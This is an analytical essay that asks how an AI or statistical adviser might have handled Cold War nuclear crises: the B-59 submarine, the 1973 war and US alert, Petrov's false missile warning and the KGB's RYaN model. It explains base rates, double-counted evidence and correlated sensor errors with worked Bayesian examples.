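The crew of B-59 needed to know whether war had started. An AI on board would have had a record of hours of explosions and a plot of the American ships, but no contact with Moscow. It might also have taken into account that the explosions had not breached the hull. Suppose it started with a 50% probability of war and estimated that the hull would stay intact for that long only 10% of the time under a real attack, but almost always under practice charges. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of war would then be about 9%.

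The 10% is a guess, and an adviser that treated the last, louder explosion as the start of a real attack would have judged an attack more likely. Still, frightened men in 50-degree heat could easily overlook this kind of evidence. The captain of B-36, which American ships also hunted for more than a day, reported seeing no aggressive action by them before he decided to surface. His judgement was easier, though, because Khrushchev had already agreed to withdraw the missiles.

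The AI would also have needed the rules for using the torpedo, and the sources give different versions:

- The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, whose book Drent compares with Huchthausen's, wrote that using the nuclear torpedo required a special order from the defence minister. On 27 October B-59 had no such order, so the AI would have advised against firing.
- The National Security Archive describes oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. The hull was intact, so the answer would again have been no.
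- In one of Huchthausen's imagined conversations, an admiral allows its use if the Americans attack, whether the submarine is under water or they have already forced it to the surface. An AI with that rule might have told Savitsky that he was entitled to fire if it took the explosions for an attack.

Drent finds the last version less credible. But if the real instructions were oral, they might never have been in the machine's files, and the machine could have confidently given Savitsky the wrong rule.

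After B-59 surfaced, there was much less time to decide. Arkhipov said the searchlights came on one to three seconds before the firing began. If Leonenko was right about what happened next, the crucial evidence was an apology flashed by the *Cony*'s signal lamp. Arkhipov could see it from the bridge, but the only information available to an AI in the control room would have been that the captain had come down the ladder shouting for a torpedo.

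### A danger outside the main decision

The American destroyers used a signal that Kennedy had approved as a safer alternative to an attack, while B-59 had orders to stay hidden. The two sets of orders were dangerous together, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could see how they were interacting on 27 October.

In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, Glaeser (2025) argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev both lost a good deal of control once their forces moved from peacetime routines into the field. But each assumed that the other was still in control, and thought local actions had been ordered from the top. For example, according to George Mason University, Kennedy and his advisers didn't know that Soviet officers had shot down the U-2 without Moscow's authorisation. If B-59 had sunk the *Cony*, they would probably have blamed Khrushchev for that too.

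An adviser could therefore have been right to prefer a blockade to an air strike and still have missed this danger. The blockade was one reason the Navy was hunting submarines, so an adviser who counted only the risk of an invasion would have thought it safer than it was. The choice between a blockade and an air strike still mattered, because if Kennedy had bombed Cuba, Savitsky's fear that war had begun would have been much closer to the truth, and the destroyers might have been dropping real depth charges.

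Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that Arkhipov "saved the world". That claim assumes that Savitsky would have fired, the torpedo would have worked, and the fighting would have spread. On the last point, Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons. Drent puts the carrier *Randolph* thirteen miles away and the torpedo's range at nineteen kilometres, or about twelve miles, so the carrier may have been just out of reach. The destroyers were much closer.

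Orlov himself thought an accident was a bigger danger than a deliberate launch, and so did Joseph Bouchard, an American naval officer who studied the Navy's operations in the crisis. Advice to Savitsky about whether war had started would have done little to prevent an accident. Stopping the explosive signals might have helped, because an exhausted crew would have had less reason to touch the torpedo.

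## October 1973: the missed warning and the nuclear alert

The replays of 1962 begin after Washington has found the missiles, whereas the crisis of October 1973 began with Israeli and American officials failing to notice that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. On the night of 24 October, a small group in the White House had a few hours to decide whether the Soviet Union was about to send troops to Egypt. A machine could plausibly have done better than people with the warning signs of the attack, because most of them were in the files. It would have helped much less in the White House, where the answer depended on what Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, meant by one sentence in a letter.

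### The signals before 6 October

American agencies reviewed their own performance in December 1973 and found that the evidence had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive, according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013). The table of signals draws on that history, the official Israeli inquiry by the Agranat Commission (1974), and the Pentagon's history, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, from the OSD Historical Office. The row on Egyptian communications comes from Keeley's *NSA Was Right* (2023), and the row on King Hussein comes from Brookings' *Enigma*.

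| Signal | Who had it | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian and Syrian forces massed at both fronts | Israel and the United States | Egypt said it was holding an exercise, and Syria's deployment could be defensive. |
| Agents reported a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions, in place by the end of September | The United States | A Syrian officer said that the build-up was defensive. |
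| Moscow flew the families of its personnel out of Egypt | Israel and the United States | It suggested that Moscow feared a war, but not who would start it. |
| Egypt tightened the security of its military communications | The United States | CIA analysts took it as one more sign of an exercise. |
| King Hussein of Jordan met Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister | Israel | People still dispute how explicit his warning was. |

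The Agranat Commission blamed the failure largely on what Israelis called "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Analysts who believed both could dismiss even a detailed Syrian battle plan as long as Egypt lacked the aircraft.

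The conception was reasonable for a war to defeat Israel, but Anwar Sadat was planning a smaller war that didn't require long-range bombers. He wanted to take a strip of land on the east bank of the Suez Canal, protected by anti-aircraft missiles on the west bank, and then negotiate. He told his top commanders about this plan in October 1972, a year before the attack.

A rule-based adviser could easily have included the conception, since "no air power, no war" is the kind of if-then statement such programs use. A better adviser would have considered the smallest war Egypt could gain from and whether Egypt already had the weapons for it.

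In a May 1973 estimate, the CIA wrote that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". The State Department's intelligence bureau went further that month, giving a "better than even bet" of war by autumn in a memo that the National Security Archive (2013) published. Yet by October the same bureau was among those assuring Henry Kissinger that no major attack was coming, and on the day the war began American analysts wrote that a military initiative "makes little sense" for Egypt. A program that stored each forecast with its expiry date could have prompted the bureau in September to explain what had changed its mind. This would have taken little effort and no secret sources.

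### How earlier alarms lowered the odds

Israel called a costly alert in April 1973 after reports of an imminent Egyptian attack, according to *We Will be Two Ismails*. Some of the reports came from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian who was passing information to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. No attack followed. The CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973), dated 5 May, came with a note that Israel still judged that Sadat would not go to war, and that judgment looked right for the next five months.

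A statistical adviser would have learned from this. One of the simplest ways to learn from a few cases is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of war = (build-ups that ended in war + 1) ÷ (all build-ups + 2)

The rule gives 1 in 2 with no cases and 1 in 4 after the two earlier build-ups at the canal. If the program also counted the alarms of April and May as two new cases, the rule would give 1 in 6, or about 17%, though those alarms may well have been part of a build-up the program had already counted.

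A program that ranked its sources by past accuracy would have done worse. After the spring, it would have trusted Israel's military intelligence more and Marwan less, just before military intelligence made the biggest mistake in its history.

The spring alarms may not have been false. Kissinger took credit for getting Moscow to make Sadat postpone an attack, although *We Will be Two Ismails* argues that Sadat had already settled the timing. Israel's alert might also have deterred him. If a warning prevents a war, the program records it as a false alarm.

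Israel relied on reservists, and it couldn't keep 200,000 of them in uniform for long without wrecking its economy. But a 17% chance of war could still justify mobilising them. If being caught unprepared would be ten times as bad as a needless mobilisation, mobilising is worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above 10%. An adviser made sceptical by four false alarms would therefore still have recommended it, while Israeli military intelligence was reporting a "low" and even "lower than low" probability. This depends on the generous starting point, though. An adviser that began by assuming that one build-up in 20 ends in war would have stayed below 10%.

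The rule also treats every build-up the same, but the one in October was different. The Agranat Commission called the forces at the front unprecedented in size and in the way they faced. American analysts made the right comparison but drew no warning from it. In the president's briefing of 5 October, quoted in Tablet, they wrote that Egypt's exercises seemed larger and more realistic than before, but that they did not look like preparations for an attack.

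A machine could have made that comparison systematically by listing what Egypt had done in each earlier exercise and marking whatever was new. It would still have needed people to tell it whether some facts made war more or less likely. When Sadat expelled most of his Soviet military advisers in 1972, Israelis and Americans thought war had become less likely, but he had removed an obstacle to it.

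The best case for a machine comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to partly declassified NSA histories that Keeley describes, the agency's specialists had concluded by September that Egypt was about to attack. The NSA was sending out about 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, and most analysts had time to digest only a small part of them. In early October it took the unusual step of sending a young briefer to the CIA to explain, but she didn't persuade anyone.

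Software could have read all 200 reports, and it might have explained why a change in Egyptian communications procedures mattered, something the CIA's analysts apparently never understood. But the evidence comes mostly from the NSA's own later accounts of a case in which it was right. Most of the reports are still secret, so outsiders can't check how often NSA staff had been just as worried before.

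### One opinion counted twice

James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, later said that the United States had good intelligence but disregarded it, "partly because we turned to the Israelis". The OSD Historical Office lists four sources that reassured Kissinger: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Israeli government. The three American agencies had taken much of their confidence from the Israelis, so the agreement among the four was weaker evidence than it seemed.

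The odds form of Bayes' theorem, which the CIA used in its Cuban replay, shows how much a reassuring intelligence report can change an estimate. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an adviser who has seen only the troop movements thinks war and peace equally likely. Israeli intelligence then reports that war is unlikely, as it would 90% of the time if no attack were coming and 30% of the time if one were. The report is three times as likely if no attack is coming, so the odds become 3 to 1 against war, and the probability of war falls to 25%.

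Now the CIA reports the same thing. If its analysts worked independently and are just as reliable, the adviser should multiply the odds against by 3 again, which gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 10%. If they simply adopted the Israeli view, their report adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 25%.

| How the adviser treats the reassurance | Odds against war | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
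| One opinion, repeated by others | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| Two independent opinions | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Four independent opinions | 81 to 1 | About 1% |
| One opinion, plus three that each carry a fifth of the weight | About 6 to 1 | About 15% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because the American agencies had their own agents and intercepts. Like the Cuban replay, it discounts their reports by raising each ratio to a power, in this case 0.2. The difference between 15% and 1% could easily determine whether a country calls up its army.

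Israel and the United States each treated the other's calm as evidence that war was unlikely. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, the Israelis were "waffling on their convictions" by 4 October and asked Washington for guidance, but got none. That afternoon the American agencies reported that they did not expect war.

The CIA's note of 5 May said that Israeli leaders were probably more worried than their assessments indicated. The CIA's later study, as quoted by VINnews, suggested that Israel deliberately understated its alarm because Kissinger was pushing it towards peace talks it didn't want. If so, Israel's reassurance deserved less weight even the first time.

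Counting evidence twice can also produce false alarms. Suppose each of the NSA's 200 weekly reports was only 10% more likely to appear before a war than before an exercise. A program that treated the reports as independent would multiply 1.1 by itself 200 times and put the odds at about 190 million to 1 for war. It would probably have given similar odds in the spring, when no war came.

The remedy is to record where each judgement came from and to merge those with a common source. This is hard because analysts don't usually record when a colleague's confidence has influenced their own. A language model reading four agencies' papers would find four differently worded arguments for the same conclusion, and might well mistake them for independent opinions.

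Israel's leaders had the opposite problem. They received only one estimate, because military intelligence was the only body in the country that assessed intelligence, and its finished papers did not show when analysts disagreed. By 5 October, five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals who read the agency's review that day had no way of knowing this. An adviser that asked each analyst for the probability of war would have found the disagreement. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how the CIA tried probability scoring on the region after the war.

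On 5 October a good adviser could have told Meir that the chance of war was between one in seven and one in two, that much of the reassurance came from a single source, and that she should call up at least part of the reserves. It could also have recommended gathering more intelligence. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had an emergency intelligence system in place behind Egyptian lines and refused to activate it. He had also promised the army enough warning to mobilise in good order, and the army had based its defence plans on that promise.

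The adviser would probably not have known the day or the hour. Zeira himself learned only at about 4:30 on the morning of 6 October that war would start that day, and he expected it at six in the evening, but Egypt and Syria attacked at two. The Agranat Commission thought the army should have called for a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This reasoning doesn't depend on hindsight, because the commissioners compared what the enemy could do with what Israel had ready to stop it.

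### The White House on 24 October

By late October Israel was winning. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ceasefire for 22 October, but the fighting went on, and Israeli forces closed in on Egypt's Third Army on the east bank of the canal. Sadat asked both superpowers to send troops to enforce the ceasefire.

At 9:35 p.m. on 24 October, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, telephoned Kissinger and read him a letter from Brezhnev to President Nixon. Most of the letter, which the State Department later published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), is an appeal to send Soviet and American forces to Egypt together. The alarm came from one sentence in the middle, where Brezhnev wrote that if Nixon would not act jointly, the Soviet Union would have "urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

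Seven officials, none of them elected, met at about 10:40 p.m. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Moscow had planned the threat in advance. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. The Soviet airlift of weapons to the Arab states had suddenly stopped, which might mean the Soviets were preparing the planes to carry troops. Soviet ships were still bringing heavy supplies, which the troops could use on arrival.

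Nixon was absent and may have been asleep. He was distraught about the Watergate scandal, and Alexander Haig, his chief of staff, had told Kissinger not to wake him. Kissinger believed that Moscow was exploiting the situation. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning president," he told Haig. Nixon's memoirs differ, saying that he asked the two men to prepare a firm response and had a military alert in mind. An AI adviser would have been advising people who weren't sure they had the authority to decide.

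At 11:41 p.m. Moorer ordered American forces around the world to DEFCON 3. The group worried that Moscow might not notice in time, so it also moved two aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division.

The group had other choices, and it took some of them as well:

| Option | If Brezhnev meant to send troops | If he was bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide alert | Might frighten him off | Gives Soviet generals a reason to ask for an alert of their own |
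| Alert of some forces | A weaker warning | A smaller provocation |
| Written reply alone | Might not be enough | Probably enough |
| Persuade Sadat to withdraw his request | Takes away the justification | Takes away the pretext |
| Make Israel stop | Takes away the main reason to go in | Gives him what he was asking for |

Berkoff's imagined machine chose the partial alert. But the last two options make sense whatever Brezhnev intended, an advantage the machine overlooked. According to the documents listed in the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, Kissinger did send Sadat a message at 11:55 p.m., partly to make him drop the invitation to Soviet troops. On Israel, he was considering the opposite course. He said that if the Soviets landed, Washington should consider telling the Israelis to hit the Third Army. Moorer objected that this would give Moscow a justification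 for intervening.

### What the data could say about Brezhnev

An adviser could have questioned the evidence. Moorer described the airborne alert as continuous, so the alert couldn't explain what had changed that evening. The airlift might have stopped because both sides had agreed to a ceasefire. The CIA (1973) had written in a 19 October memorandum that transport problems "virtually preclude" sending large Soviet ground forces in the short run. That didn't rule out a small force, and Kissinger talked of 5,000 to 6,000 men, enough for Moscow to take credit for stopping Israel.

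None of this would have revealed whether Brezhnev was bluffing. A leader would put paratroopers on alert whether he planned to send them or only wanted others to believe he would. If the evidence is about equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change, however many satellite images and intercepts the adviser has.

There was also a report that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. JTA, citing declassified CIA briefings, says this was why the United States went on alert. The OSD Historical Office's account of the meeting doesn't mention the ship, so its role in the alert is doubtful. Even a week later, Schlesinger and CIA director William Colby disagreed about whether there were Soviet nuclear weapons in Egypt, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973).

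The American files did contain a good explanation for Brezhnev's anger. After negotiating the ceasefire in Moscow, Kissinger had cabled that Washington would understand if Israel took "some additional time" before stopping, and then told Meir in person that she would hear no violent protests if something happened overnight while he was flying home. Schlesinger didn't know about this. On 23 October, Brezhnev had already pressed for a quick answer about the ceasefire in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), and Nixon had replied that he understood the Egyptians had broken it.

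During the meeting Kissinger asked, "What did we do wrong?" An AI adviser with access to his cables could have answered that a Soviet leader who thought he had been cheated had a reason, unrelated to Watergate, to write that letter. The Soviets might still have sent troops, but this explanation makes stopping Israel look like the most useful response. However, Kissinger had asked for total discretion about the cable, so he might not have let the AI read it.

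### The Politburo the next morning

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met at 11:30 a.m. Moscow time on 25 October, about 4:30 a.m. in Washington. The Americans delivered their written reply to the Soviet embassy more than an hour later, so Soviet leaders began discussing the alert before they had an explanation for it. Dobrynin learned of the alert from the radio, according to a Soviet record that the Wilson Center (2024) published.

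Victor Israelyan, a Foreign Ministry official who attended the meeting, described it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* (1993). Brezhnev, who thought he had proposed joint action, was indignant and puzzled. "What has that to do with the letter which I sent to Nixon?" he asked. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, thought the Soviet Union should have answered mobilisation with mobilisation. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men and said Soviet troops should occupy the Golan Heights to save Syria.

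Most of the others were against it. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, flatly rejected sending troops, and even Grechko agreed that the army wasn't ready. Then Brezhnev suggested not responding at all. He said Nixon had become too nervous and they should let him cool down. Most of the Politburo welcomed the idea.

The OSD Historical Office adds that Brezhnev had put the threat into the letter himself, as a bluff, and that the Kremlin understood little about Watergate. Kissinger had suspected that hard-liners had forced Brezhnev to make the threat. So the group in Washington was wrong about who had made the threat, why he made it and what he thought of Nixon.

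### Did the alert work?

The Nixon Foundation (2014) says that the alert shocked the Soviets and that Sadat withdrew his request. The Department of Defense's *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study later released by the Pentagon, calls American nuclear signalling in the war "both useless and irrelevant". Israelyan agrees. He says that the Soviet general staff had no plan to intervene and that the alert's main effect was to delay Brezhnev's speech to a peace congress by one day.

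Israelyan was in the room, which makes his account hard to dismiss. But he published it twenty years later, and the lack of a plan on 25 October doesn't show what Moscow would have done if Israel had gone on to destroy the Third Army. According to Daily Alert's summary of an article by the historian Sergey Radchenko on newer Soviet documents, Brezhnev asked the Politburo to consider further measures, such as a naval force off Tel Aviv. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, argued against sending troops because it would mean a confrontation with the United States. He might have argued this without the alert, but the alert can't have weakened his case.

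On 25 October, the Americans raised their alert, Sadat dropped his request for Soviet and American troops, and the Security Council passed a new ceasefire resolution with UN observers and peacekeepers. Any of these might have been enough to prevent a Soviet intervention, and they happened too close together to separate their effects. On the Soviet evidence, it seems more likely that no intervention was coming and that the alert was unnecessary. The alert was also riskier than it looked from Washington, because the calls for Soviet mobilisation that Israelyan reports were made in response to it.

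That verdict relies on facts that were hidden at the time, so it shouldn't count against advice given that night. Recommending the alert at 11 p.m. would have been defensible for an AI, but giving a confident estimate of the chance of a Soviet landing, high or low, would not.

The disagreement also matters for any system that learns from past crises, because what it learns from this one depends on whose account is in the data. Nixon told reporters on 26 October that the Soviet Union had been planning to send a substantial force and that his response had been as firm as Brezhnev's letter. A program trained on that account would learn that a worldwide nuclear alert makes Moscow back down, while one trained on Israelyan's would learn that the alert nearly provoked a Soviet mobilisation and that Brezhnev prevented one by ignoring the alert.

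## September 1983: the false missile warning and Stanislav Petrov

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had a few minutes to work out whether a computer display was wrong. A data-driven adviser should be better suited to this problem than to the one Kissinger and his colleagues faced in October 1973, when they had a few hours to work out what Brezhnev meant by a letter. The answer to Petrov's problem depends less on a leader's intentions and more on how often a warning system makes mistakes.

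### Five launches on a screen

Petrov was on duty shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko ("eye"), a new system of satellites watching American missile bases. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the Soviet Union wanted the system because radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left about 15 minutes to respond. The satellites looked for the hot exhaust of a missile soon after launch, and could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes.

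Petrov described the alarm in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded, a red screen showed the word "launch", and the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later the siren went off again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed to "missile strike".

Petrov had a few reasons to doubt the alert. Other operators who were watching the American missile forces told him they had registered nothing, but under the rules they were only a support service and the duty officer was to rely on the computer. The alert also looked too good, because a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed a target, and Petrov wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. According to Physics Today, his main reason was the size of the attack, since he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a barrage,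 not five missiles.

Petrov later talked about a funny feeling in his gut, but he also knew the warning system, Oko, unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. The military had put Oko into service in late 1982 although it wasn't fully ready. Podvig found in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that only seven of the first 13 satellites had worked for more than 100 days.

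### What Petrov could and could not decide

Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. He was passing on an assessment and had no control over a launch. His centre checked satellite warnings and forwarded them to the main early-warning command centre. Above that command centre were the Air Defence Forces, the General Staff and the political leadership. Forden and his co-authors think the alarm may have reached the General Staff automatically, because officers there seem to have been calling Petrov for more information.

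Podvig concludes that early warning had a rather limited role in Soviet nuclear operations. Soviet forces were designed to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards, so on a satellite alarm alone the General Staff would probably only have issued a preliminary command to get them ready. That would still have been dangerous in such a tense autumn. Podvig's conclusion casts doubt on the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, and on the BBC's description of Soviet retaliation as "almost certain" if he had confirmed the attack.

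Much of this is hard to check. Podvig (2025) calls the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents virtually nonexistent, and most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Even sources that admire Petrov disagree about what he did. Forden and his co-authors write that he "took no action", while the BBC says he made the telephone call.

An AI adviser in the bunker would therefore have had to advise Petrov on how likely an attack was and what to report to headquarters, but not on whether to launch.

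### Sunlight on high clouds

Oko's satellites could detect a missile only against black space, so they watched the American bases at a grazing angle, across the edge of the Earth. When the alarm sounded, the satellite Cosmos 1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line. High clouds near the base could therefore have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, and different clouds could have produced the different "launches".

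Forden and colleagues call it a guess that reflections from clouds caused the false warning, but the guess fits what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it began keeping a backup satellite over the Atlantic so it could see the missile bases from two directions at once. RFE/RL reports that a computer program was supposed to filter out such cloud reflections but failed.

The reflection was a hidden fact that night, but anyone with the satellite's orbit and the date could have calculated the alignment. The designers knew that sunlight could be a problem, since Podvig says they had several satellites watch the same area partly so that the sun and clouds would not blind all of them at once. However, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational, so there may have been no earlier example to learn from.

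An adviser that tracked the sun could have alerted Petrov that Cosmos 1382 was pointed almost straight at it. This would have been very useful, but designers tend to think of such a feature after reading about the 1983 false alarm.

### How likely was an attack, given the alarm?

Bayes' theorem shows what the adviser needed to know. All the inputs here are invented. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 100,000, and that Oko would raise an alarm in 90% of real attacks. Suppose also that it raised a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. Then the chance of an attack, given an alarm, was

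(0.00001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9%

In 100 million such nights, there would be 1,000 attacks, and Oko would detect 900 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Now suppose the designers had claimed that Oko would raise a false alarm only once in 10 million nights. The same 100 million nights would contain about 10 false alarms and still 900 real ones, so an alarm would mean a 99% chance of attack.

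Petrov's point about the five missiles lowers the odds of an attack. If a warning of only five missiles is 100 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, the odds fall by a factor of 100.

| False-alarm rate given to the machine | Chance of attack after an alarm | After counting only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 nights | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| Once in 100,000 nights | 47% | 0.9% |
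| Once in 10 million nights | 99% | 47% |

The AI's advice depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, which someone has to supply, and in 1983 nobody knew that rate well. Oko had been in service for about a year, and testing a claim of one false alarm in 10 million nights by experience would take about 27,000 years.

A designer might reach such a figure by multiplying probabilities. If each of 29 checks let through half of all false signals, and the checks were independent, only one false signal in about 537 million would pass them all. But all the checks examined data from the same satellites, and a reflection bright enough to pass one might easily pass the rest. Petrov was therefore reasonable to be suspicious of an alert that had passed every check, although a simple program would have counted each pass as more evidence of an attack.

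Operating experience gives a much less impressive figure. If Oko had run for 300 nights without a false alarm, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of a false alarm at 1 in 302 per night, and an alarm would mean about a 0.3% chance of attack. American warning systems had a similar record. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, told Senate investigators that its computers and communication equipment produced false information two or three times a year.

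The starting chance of an attack matters too. One in 100,000 per night is about one attack in 270 years, which someone in Moscow that autumn might have thought too low. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, an alarm from even a system with one false alarm every 1,000 nights would mean a 47% chance of attack, before considering the number of missiles.

### Is five missiles too few?

The factor of 100 needs defending, because Brookings expects that a machine would probably have read the five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. If one real attack in ten began that way and half of all false alarms looked like such an attack, the pattern would be only five times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. The 99% figure would still be about 95%.

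But Montana was an odd place to launch such an attack from. A missile from there would have given the leadership perhaps half an hour to escape, while a submarine's missile could reach Moscow in 17 to 22 minutes, by Podvig's figures. An adviser could have worked this out from information available in 1983.

It could also have found two reasons for caution. Oko wasn't built to detect launches from submarines, so the five missiles might have been only the visible part of a larger attack. A massive attack would also start with one launch on the screen, so a low count in the first minute was weak evidence of a false alarm. That evidence became stronger with each minute without a sixth missile.

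### An algorithm that argues for restraint

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes using AI to show that an alert is false. He distinguishes the stress of having too much information and too little time from the stress of fearing that one might cause an enormous loss of life. Satellites, radars and computers already help with the first. For the second, he wants an algorithm that could give reasons to believe no launch is happening, even when everyone expects an attack. Developers would train it on past false alerts, and it would check alarms from more than the technical perspective. He cites Petrov as one of the people who did this without a machine.

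This is a good idea, but a program trained on past false alerts is best at recognising mistakes that have happened before. It might not have recognised sunlight as the cause of the 1983 alert, though it might have done so easily a few years later, once the Soviet Union had records of similar reflections.

The training data would also contain no real attacks. A program that answered "false alarm" every time would have a perfect record so far, but it would be useless in a real attack. Developers could add simulated attacks, but they would have to check whether the program argued less convincingly for restraint in those cases than in false alarms. If its arguments were equally convincing in both, they should not change anyone's mind.

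The opposite view is that a machine following doctrine would have reported an attack. The bunker already had such a machine. Oko's computer applied its rules to the reflections and classified them as a missile strike, and protocol required Petrov to go by the computer. A second program with the same rules would have classified the reflections the same way.

### Sensors that share a fault

Whether Sankaran's algorithm would have done better depends largely on where it got its data. Suppose an AI adviser had read the same signal from Cosmos 1382 and also reported that missiles were coming. If it was as reliable as Oko and its errors were independent of Oko's, its report would have raised the chance of attack from 0.9% to about 89%. If it was using the same reflections, the chance should have stayed at 0.9%. An officer who saw two systems agree might well have believed the higher figure.

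Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives an American example from November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational warning computer and produced a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for an attack, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real one. Only someone who could look outside the sensor data could have spotted the mistake.

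That is probably too pessimistic about machines connected directly to the sensors. The Cato Institute counts four serious false alerts, two of them American, and says that in three of them satellites reassured leaders that no attack was under way. If the 1979 alarm was one of these, as seems likely, an AI reading the satellites directly would have seen no missiles, while one reading the output of the computer with the tape would have seen hundreds or thousands. (The fourth alert was Petrov's, in which the satellites were the problem.)

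Radar was the obvious independent check for Petrov, since it works on different physical principles. Suppose the radars would detect a real attack 95% of the time once the missiles were above the horizon, and would show nothing if there was no attack. If they then showed nothing, the odds of an attack would fall by a factor of 20. The 99% estimate would drop to about 82%, and the 47% estimate, which already accounts for the warning showing only five missiles, to about 4%.

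But even in a real attack, the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes, and a careless adviser might have taken that as reassuring. Solar noise could also affect radars. It had triggered warnings at two Soviet radar sites in December 1982, though two different kinds of sensor were unlikely to produce the same error at the same moment. A second satellite in a different position would have been a faster check, and by 1982 Oko had enough satellites for more than one to watch the American bases for most of the day.

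The best advice would have been to tell headquarters that the alarm was probably false and that nothing independent had confirmed it, and to say when the radars should detect the missiles if they were real. Petrov later put the odds at 50-50, and reporting a malfunction was still sensible at those odds. If the missiles had been real, the radars would have given a second warning, though with about half the time left. If he had wrongly confirmed an attack, the General Staff might have started preparing for war.

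Independent data helps only if people are allowed to act on it. On 3 June 1980, displays at American command centres showed hundreds and then thousands of incoming missiles because a faulty 47-cent chip was inserting the digit 2 into messages. The officers also had direct data from satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and NORAD gave an all-clear about three minutes after the first false reading. But bomber crews had already received orders to start their engines, and the alert took 33 minutes to end. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* suggests it might have helped if the officers' checklist had let them report that they distrusted the display and couldn't explain what it showed.

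## November 1983: Able Archer and the Soviet computer that scored the risk of attack

Petrov's satellites could warn of an American attack only after missiles had left the ground. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, wanted much earlier warning, and in the 1970s it built a computer model to help. The model's results reportedly went to Soviet leaders, which gives historians a real case of data-driven advice to study. In November 1983 NATO's Able Archer exercise rehearsed the kind of attack the KGB was looking for.

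### How the model worked

Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Its account of the computer relies on secret sources, so outsiders can't check the figures against Soviet documents.

The KGB called the program RYaN or VRYaN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and began running it in 1979. The program used a database of 40,000 military, political and economic facts, each given its own weight in the result. The KGB reportedly chose the kinds of facts that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

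The program then scored Soviet strength against American strength, which it fixed at 100.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The reading by 1984 |
| Below 40 | The KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The KGB sent the Politburo monthly reports based on the model. The board gives no score for 1983, so the score during Able Archer is unknown. The board repeats a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks if its score had fallen below 40, but it found no sign that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score. It couldn't tell how much the model influenced Soviet leaders.

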